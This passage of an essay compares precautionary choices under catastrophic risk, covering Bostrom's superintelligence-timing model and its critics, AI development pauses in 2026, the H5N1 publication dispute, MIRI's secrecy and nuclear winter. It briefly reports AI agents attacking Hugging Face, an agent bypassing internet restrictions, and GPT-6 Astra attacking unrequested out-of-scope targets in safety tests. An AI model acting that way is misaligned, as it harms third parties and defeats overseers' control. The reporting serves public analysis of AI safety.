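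This also shows that Bostrom's timing model makes a questionable assumption when it converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That is more than three times the real rate, because most people now alive will die decades from now. At 2.5%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least two percentage points. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers it by just about that much, so the model recommends waiting less than a year. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a best wait of about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but the right answer on Bostrom's own premises is much closer to a decade than to the model's eight months.

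### Developing fast and pausing late

So far the model has assumed that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks the research will speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers will be able to study the system and use it in their work. He expects the easy discoveries to run out after that. In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that.

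On these assumptions, a month of delay is most useful just after the capability arrives. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years of preparation if possible, build the system at once, and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it.

The advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose for illustration. Safety researchers may well learn more from a finished system than from its predecessors, but nobody has measured how much more. The advice also requires that somebody be able to stop at the crucial moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. He acknowledges that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is a few months. Developing AI quickly until the pause could make this worse, since companies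 that have spent years trying to overtake each other will reach that point close together, each with a strong reason not to be the one that stops.

Bostrom is more wary of pauses imposed by governments. A government might exempt military work, which would continue with less public scrutiny. An international ban might drive research into secret programmes, or require so much surveillance that it encouraged tyranny. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, progress after it ended could be dangerously abrupt. A pause that came too early might also discredit later calls for one. And a temporary ban might become permanent, which could be an existential catastrophe under his wide definition. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he grants that a campaign for a pause could do some good even if it failed, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

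### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks it is reasonable to require a solid majority of the world's population. Jan Kulveit made a related point in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A surgeon normally asks the patient, he noted, but a planner decides in the model, and the patient's wishes are left out.

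Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the odds, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which is persuasive partly because we imagine a willing patient. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 20% death rate on someone who wants it, but not on a whole ward in which some patients have refused. Launching superintelligence is more like operating on the whole ward, because it cannot be limited to people who consent.

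People would also have good reasons to disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that the old, sick and poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades and still benefit. He argues that if policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, they should generally favour an earlier launch. That assumes the worst off would receive the treatments, and one commenter doubted that anyone but billionaires would live for 1,400 years.

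### Children and later generations

Other critics said that the model misdescribes what existing people want, since many would give up some of their own prospects for their children or so that humanity continues. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and concludes that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive and leaves out the wish for humanity to still exist in 2200.

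A commenter tested how much this omission affects the results by rerunning the basic model with people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Expected lifespan fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Even a modest concern for the future therefore removes most of the hurry. (The same commenter found a mistake in one of the published waiting times, which should be 31.4 years rather than 14.3.)

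Another commenter pointed out that the model treats two very different proposals as equivalent. In one, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone a very long life. In the other, somebody kills 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live that long. Almost everyone would find the second proposal monstrous, yet it guarantees survivors who can have children. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the second proposal produces much greater inequality. Both differences matter, but the model includes neither, so anyone who relies on them concedes that life expectancy can't settle the question.

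Bostrom replies that he was studying one component of a plausible moral view and would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. Häggström calls the paper's caveat on this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then disown it. That is too harsh, because the restriction to existing people is in the subtitle and philosophers often follow an assumption to see where it leads. But in the paper's conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating in that sentence that this holds only on one moral view, and hurried readers will probably remember the analogy.

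### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom agrees that the case for hurrying would be much weaker if people could live longer without superintelligence. He writes that if we became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of us would still be alive at the end. One critic complained that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough. Others mentioned cryonics, the practice of preserving people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

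In his replies, Bostrom said that progress in either cryonics or research on ageing would justify a slower approach to superintelligence. He was not optimistic about cryonics, which has attracted very few people even though he thinks there is a decent chance that it already works. He said that research on ageing has been slow, but suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

The possibility that specialised AI could find treatments for ageing and disease deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. If it could, a halt on superintelligence that still allowed such systems would harm patients much less, just as a ban on mirror bacteria does them little harm if it exempts mirror molecules. It is uncertain whether specialised AI could find these treatments, and new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. But deaths during a delay count fully against it only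 if superintelligence is the sole way to prevent them.

### Growth against extinction

Economists usually begin with income rather than lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how great a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. He imagines AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He stresses that he made up these risk figures.

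In Jones's model, society should keep using the AI as long as the year's growth is worth more than the year's risk. Jones calculates that Americans today value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, so society should begin. If the risk were 2%, the loss would be 12%, and society should stop immediately. As people get richer, they put a higher money value on their lives, and at a 1% risk they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

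How long people should run the AI depends on a parameter called gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If gamma is 1, people still care a good deal about further riches, so they should run the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. At higher values of gamma, even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to well-being, so it could never justify a large risk.

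The acceptable risk is higher if AI also saves lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra televisions do. In slides on the same model, Jones (2025) reports that even with gamma at 3, people should accept a risk of about 25% if AI would halve the death rate. To someone who cares only about surviving, it makes no difference whether cancer or AI kills her. So two people who agree about the danger of AI may disagree about delay because one expects mainly wealth from it and the other expects cures. Neither Jones nor Bostrom has evidence that AI will lengthen life by the amounts they assume.

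In Jones's original model, society can't make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) adds this option in *'The AI Dilemma'*. In August 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error that had hidden cases in which some pause is best.

Spending on safety can replace some of the delay. American policymakers' usual valuations imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. In Bostrom's tables, with all his adjustments and a starting risk of 20%, faster safety research that raises the annual reduction in risk from a tenth to a half cuts the risk at launch from 18% to 4% and lengthens the optimal delay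 by only about a year. Money may not be able to buy research that effective, but someone who wants both safety and early cures should try funding it before deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

### Pauses requested and pauses taken

In a March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but the leading companies did not agree to the pause. Six months is short by the standards of Bostrom's tables, but on his account the pause would have come at a stage when pausing achieves relatively little.

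Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made a more specific promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is the weakness of relying on the leading developer to use up its lead, because no developer has a significant lead in a close race.

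OpenAI did pause training that summer, after its systems had caused harm. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI responded with a much broader suspension covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was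 given.

OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It set this condition for itself and will judge whether the condition has been met, whereas the scientists at Asilomar agreed on rules with their rivals.

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on the harm such a pause could do to patients. About 2.4 million people die in two weeks. If the first pause postponed superintelligence by the full two weeks, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the pause would have to lower that risk by about 0.02 percentage points to benefit people now alive. The actual delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI can make up some of the time and its competitors kept working.

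Häggström had criticised Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, along with Bostrom, for an essay that described the dangers of AI at length but insisted on pushing ahead. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, the only step Anthropic committed to on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Admitting evaluators does not by itself slow AI development, but it could help companies trust one another's promises to slow down.

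Others saw no need for a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's delay of one of its own models, implying that each company could decide for itself when to wait (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

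Zuckerberg's approach may be enough for a defect in one company's product. It is much less suited to the danger Bostrom and Jones have in mind, because one company's restraint does not protect anyone from a catastrophe caused by another. A company that pauses alone also deprives patients of very little, since its competitors will deliver most of the benefits at about the same time. If all the companies paused, people would be better protected, but patients would lose more.

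## Publishing or withholding dangerous findings: the H5N1 influenza papers and MIRI's secrecy

Postponing an experiment may prevent a danger from arising. Once a scientist has done the experiment, publishing it may be dangerous because it tells other people how to repeat it. Withholding the result is also a form of caution, but it prevents others from using the finding. It also makes the scientist harder to hold accountable, since outsiders can't check work they haven't seen.

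### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September of that year, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had obtained a similar result. The US government had funded both studies, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

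US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts, to review the papers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board's members unanimously advised against publishing either one in full. They wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to insist on this. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was also no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after scientists had submitted them.

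In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year. They defended the work as safe and important but acknowledged the public alarm. In February, after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers.

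The board met on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. NIH endorsed the advice in April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science* (CIDRAP, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). The government granted him a licence at the end of the month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

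### Why the board changed its advice

The two sides on the board disagreed mainly about the facts. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not seem to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did, and that someone could soon misuse it. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

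The board had also found its first proposal impractical. It had wanted to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Board member Ken Berns told *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for doing this and no agency was willing to create one. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and withholding the details from almost everyone. Michael Osterholm, who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, later complained to NIH that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce a vote for publication.

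The March findings also observed that waiting until a paper reaches a journal is a bad way to catch dangerous research. By then the scientists have done the work, their colleagues have heard about it, and reviewers have copies. The US government has since tried to intervene earlier, when scientists apply for funding.

### From the funding pause to the 2026 ban

In October 2014 the White House froze federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The freeze followed several accidents at government laboratories that summer, including the shipment of live anthrax. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group had asked for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been assessed. A rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka answered that the research was essential and that its benefits were hard to predict.

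The Department of Health and Human Services lifted its freeze in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals individually. Epstein reports that it reviewed only four in seven years, approving two with changes, funding the harmless part of a third and rejecting the fourth. Yet in a survey by other researchers, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of the research.

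The rules on sharing results changed too. In 2013 the department would fund this kind of H5N1 research only if the scientists were expected to share their results broadly. By 2017 the government's guidance instead called for scientists to communicate their results "responsibly", which allowed for withholding some of them.

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a new one, which left institutions unsure which rules to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) suggested that Congress might look into this. The White House then missed its own deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

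The U.S. government's new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, bar federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, if it could seriously harm society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) interprets this as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and supports it. A footnote in the policy also bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. An independent body will review borderline proposals, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

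*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, counts information hazards among the possible harms to society. Researchers on borderline projects may have to warn journals before submitting a paper, but journals are free to decide whether to apply stricter review. ASPR says the government does not intend to impede publication.

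Microbiologists object that the prohibited categories are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said shutting down some of this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that are "too permissive" or "too restrictive". Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 are still on hold while it writes its detailed rules, which CIDRAP expects in mid-November.

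### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm, either directly or by enabling someone to do harm. False rumours can also be dangerous, but they can be countered with a correction, which isn't possible for a true recipe for a weapon.

Bostrom distinguished several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that lets people work out the details themselves. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people to the most dangerous items among many public facts. The bird flu dispute involved all three. By the time the board met, Fouchier had already told a conference that the virus could be made to spread between ferrets, so redaction could protect only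 the details. The argument over redaction also drew worldwide attention to the papers.

The value of secrecy also depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. If a rival laboratory would publish in a year, secrecy gains a year at most. That year is almost worthless unless health officials know that they need to use it to stockpile vaccines.

### When many people can each decide

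More than one person could often release a dangerous discovery, so the unilateralist's curse applies to publishing as well as to building mirror bacteria. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). An EA Forum article (2022) gives other examples, including leaking information about weapons and introducing rabbits to Australia.

Suppose ten groups have made the same discovery, and it would be best if nobody released it. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one group releases it is about 65%, even though no group is careless.

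Like the mirror-life example, this calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed safety study, the chance of release would be only 10%. The calculation also assumes that they share the same aims. If one group wants fame more than safety, the danger comes from its motives, and better judgement won't remove it.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, the tendency for auctions to be won by bidders who overestimated the prize. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Similarly, a group about to publish can ask why the other nine have kept quiet. To bring the joint risk back down to 10%, each group would have to cut its chance of a mistake to about 1%.

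Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which each person defers to the group's judgement, which the group might reach by discussion or a vote. If six of the ten had to favour release, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about one in 7,000, still assuming that each person's mistakes are independent of the others'.

Deferring to the majority can lead to a very different decision from deferring to whoever is most worried. Suppose that releasing a discovery would do good, but each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If every group has a veto, at least one will block the release about 65% of the time. In March 2012 majority rule cleared Fouchier's paper for release, whereas requiring unanimity would have blocked it. The result also depended on which group decided, since the Geneva meeting had called for full publication while the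 American board still advised withholding details.

### A lone dissenter who was right

From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what they had. The study continued after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Doctors could read about it in medical journals, and few objected. Peter Buxtun, who traced infections for the service in San Francisco, complained to his superiors in 1966 and 1968. In 1969 a panel of doctors convened by the government recommended continuing the study. Buxtun eventually gave documents to a journalist. The Associated Press published the story in July 1972, and the government ended the study within months.

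If Buxtun had deferred to the panel, the study would probably have continued for longer. A defender of conformity could correctly say that the officials did not share his aims, or that the group should have included the men in the study, who would hardly have voted against treatment. But nearly anyone who loses a vote can say that the wrong people voted, so the principle is of little use until someone has settled who belongs to the group.

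Buxtun's disclosure also differed from the release of a dangerous method because a mistake would have done limited harm. If he had been wrong, the officials could have answered him in public. A public reply would not make a published recipe for a pathogen less dangerous, and nobody could take the recipe back. Deference therefore makes most sense where a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent, and where the group has nothing to gain by staying silent.

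Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience doesn't clearly support their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone usually helps. Dissidents and mavericks have done a lot of good, but few in history could have started a pandemic, and we are more likely to remember the ones who turned out to be right.

### MIRI's secret research

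The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a policy of secrecy before it had any particular finding to withhold. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety.

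MIRI wanted to understand advanced AI well enough to make it safe, but Soares feared that the same understanding would help others build powerful systems sooner. He also thought that researchers who expect to publish may avoid ideas that look unsafe to share, and that secrecy lets them pursue such ideas and decide later whether to publish. He suggested that working in isolation sometimes helps scientists develop new ways of thinking before they have to explain them to others. MIRI continued to publish some of its other work.

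Two years later, *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the secret research had made limited progress and that MIRI was moving away from it. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders now thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make superintelligence safe in time, and wanted governments to agree to stop its development. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

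Hiding technical methods while publicising a danger is consistent. But MIRI's pessimism rests partly on its own failed attempts, and outsiders still know little about them. A detailed account would have let others judge whether the problem was really so hard or MIRI had chosen a bad approach, and might have kept them from repeating the attempt. MIRI could reply that a failed safety idea may still help someone build a more powerful system, although this becomes less convincing as companies move beyond the ideas of 2018.

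### From GPT-2 to restricted cyber models

OpenAI chose an option between publishing and withholding for GPT-2, a language model that continued any text a user gave it. In February 2019 the company published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

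OpenAI's follow-up findings were mixed. Readers in one study rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version released in August. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay might have prevented some misuse, but that seems unlikely, because two young computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy of the full model in August without any obvious harm. Recreating it took about $50,000 worth of computing.

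GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and OpenAI had much better evidence of danger when it restricted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Before release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

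OpenAI can also change access to Astra more easily than it could with GPT-2. Anyone could download GPT-2 and keep it, but customers use Astra through OpenAI's service, so the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access. During the delay, trusted security teams can look for weaknesses before criminals have similar tools. But this leaves out defenders whom OpenAI doesn't choose, such as a small hospital's computer staff. Limiting customers' access also doesn't control what a company's models do inside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents showed.

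### Checking work that nobody can read

Secrecy keeps research from critics who might find a mistake, including a mistake about how dangerous the research is. At the Geneva meeting and afterwards, the bird flu researchers supplied unpublished data and clarified what they had done. Most of the board then judged the work less dangerous than it had first appeared. If only the researchers and their friends had read the papers, the original alarm might never have been tested.

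Secrecy can also lead colleagues to duplicate one another's work. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that researchers there were told not to ask each other about their projects, in case someone had to reveal that a project was secret. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. The executive would then have to spot every useful connection, including those the researchers would have noticed by talking to each other.

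Critics also charge that "information hazard" can be an excuse for weak work. Outsiders cannot distinguish an institute hiding a dangerous breakthrough from one that has found nothing, so a donor who accepts secrecy without question will fund both. MIRI's admission that its research had made little progress is good evidence against bad faith, since an institute trying to conceal failure would be unlikely to announce it. But donors had to wait for MIRI to tell them, and the people who decided what to withhold also judged whether the work was succeeding.

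Defenders of secrecy reply that publication, unlike withholding, can't be reversed. They can also cite atomic physics, where Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to persuade other physicists to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals, and a French team published anyway. The following year Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that it was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this held back the German project, but publishing Fermi's measurement could only have helped it.

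Fermi and Szilard, however, were withholding a specific number from a specific enemy, and the colleagues who needed it could still check it. MIRI's default of secrecy covered nearly all the work in its new programme before anyone had assessed that work. The more a secrecy policy covers, the more harmless work it will hide, and the less outsiders can infer from the secrecy.

Some of this trade-off is avoidable. The British testers of Astra and the American board in 2012 examined sensitive material and reported their conclusions without publishing dangerous details. MIRI could have asked two or three outside researchers to read its secret work in confidence and say publicly whether it was any good. Reviewers might leak, and qualified, independent ones are hard to find in a small field. But confidential review is less risky than publishing everything, and it would have given donors something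 better than the institute's word. Setting dates to reconsider secrecy would also help, as it does in a moratorium, because under MIRI's default a forgotten idea would stay secret for good.

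## Warning the public before scientists agree: nuclear winter

Scientists who discover a danger, rather than a dangerous method, usually want everybody to hear about it, but they still have to decide when to speak. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told millions of Americans that a nuclear war could freeze much of the planet. Most other scientists could not read the paper behind his claim until almost eight weeks later. Later research found that his most frightening numbers were too high, although scientists still disagree about how far off they were.

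### How a war could cause a winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires across wide areas. With enough fuel, the fires might merge into firestorms, whose hot rising air can carry soot many kilometres up. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles there, which makes them rise higher. Less sunlight would then reach the ground, temperatures and rainfall would drop, and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

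The idea came partly from observations of Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and the surface beneath was unusually cold. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon applied what they learned to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and their results roughly matched the measured cooling. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning forests and cities would produce huge quantities of smoke. Sagan's group, which by then included Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman, added smoke to its calculations.

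*Nuclear winter*, often called TTAPS after its five authors' initials, appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), average daylight fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. The main case was a 5,000-megaton war with a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry. A simulated war of only 100 megatons, all on cities, was almost as bad.

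Their one-dimensional climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air under the year's average sunlight, and calculated land and ocean separately. It had no wind to carry the ocean's warmth over the land, and a war in July had the same effect as one in January. They acknowledged that, because of the oceans, the real temperature drops might be about 30% smaller inland and 70% smaller on the coasts. The model also underestimated how long the cold would last, because it did not account for the sun lifting the smoke.

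### *Parade* before *Science*

Sagan's article *Nuclear Winter* appeared on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He gave a temperature of −25°C for all land except narrow strips of coast, leaving out the correction for inland areas. He wrote that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and that only "points of detail" were still in dispute. He also saw "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who organised a conference on the findings with Sagan, later spoke more cautiously. According to Beard and Bronson, he said his group "could not exclude" the possibility that scattered survivors would eventually die out.

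The conference took place soon after the article, and its organisers sought press coverage. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, quotes one of the promoters as saying the timing helped because reporters had come back from the American invasion of Grenada with little to write about. In a longer article for policymakers, Sagan (1983) called for cutting strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size, and his footnotes listed the scientific papers as "in press".

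Some colleagues objected to the science and others to the campaign. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that Teller did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but argued that nobody could know. Ross adds that Teller's laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, stood to gain from the military build-up that Sagan opposed. Such a motive is harder to attribute to Kerry Emanuel, an MIT meteorologist, who complained in *Nature* in 1986 that nuclear winter research had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

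Scientists had reviewed the work before Sagan publicised it. But other scientists who doubted the −25°C figure could not yet look up how he had got it, and by the time the paper came out, the public had already heard the conclusion.

Toon, Ackerman and Pollack, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, also faced pressure to keep quiet. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on a biography of Sagan, reports that the centre's director was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration and objected to the work until Sagan intervened. Sagan had a university post and his own audience, so he was much better placed to speak than his co-authors.

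### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait oil fires

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research repeated the calculation with a three-dimensional model that included winds, oceans and seasons. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they found average cooling of roughly 10 to 15°C at northern middle latitudes after a summer war, and much less after a winter one. People began to call this "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider gave the original apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability". They still thought the danger was real, because a much smaller drop in temperature during the growing season can ruin a harvest.

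In 1990 Turco, Toon and the rest of the original five published a reappraisal, *Climate and Smoke*. They called the 1983 figures "first-order estimates" and restated them as average land cooling of 10 to 25°C. Their new range for a summer war was 10 to 20°C, with much deeper cooling in some places. By this reckoning the average had changed fairly little. But *Parade* had given its readers something close to the extreme inland figure, so the revision looked to them like a retreat.

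Sagan's next public forecast did more damage to his reputation. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, he warned that if Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The Iraqis lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground around the Gulf, but very little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not harm the Asian harvests. In his book *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

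The oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate burning wells don't produce the single enormous updraught of a burning city. But Sagan had used the same theory to make a specific prediction on television about the smoke, and within months everyone could see that he was wrong, so it was fair to judge him on it.

### Did the warning change policy?

Beard and Bronson suggest that scientific concern about existential risk may have influenced global policy most directly in the case of nuclear winter. They credit Sagan and his colleagues with encouraging opposition to Reagan's missile defence plan, inspiring a Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and keeping both sides in talks on strategic arms. They also write that Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan was "a major influence on ending [nuclear] proliferation", but the quoted words are Smithsonian Magazine's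 summary of what Gorbachev said.

Other testimony indicates that the idea reached the American and Soviet leaders. In a February 1985 clip used by Retro Report, Reagan said that "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that a nuclear war would leave no victor, and he mentioned nuclear winter by name. In the same programme, the physicist Frank von Hippel says Gorbachev testified that the idea had increased his concern about nuclear war. Von Hippel was well placed to know, and his later memoir (von Hippel, 2013) describes how American scientists worked with a committee of Soviet colleagues during those years.

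Testimony like this can show that leaders had heard the warning and took it seriously, but not what they would have done without it. Reagan had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and the strategic arms talks began that year. He kept his missile defence plan. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter, if real, supported the policies it already had.

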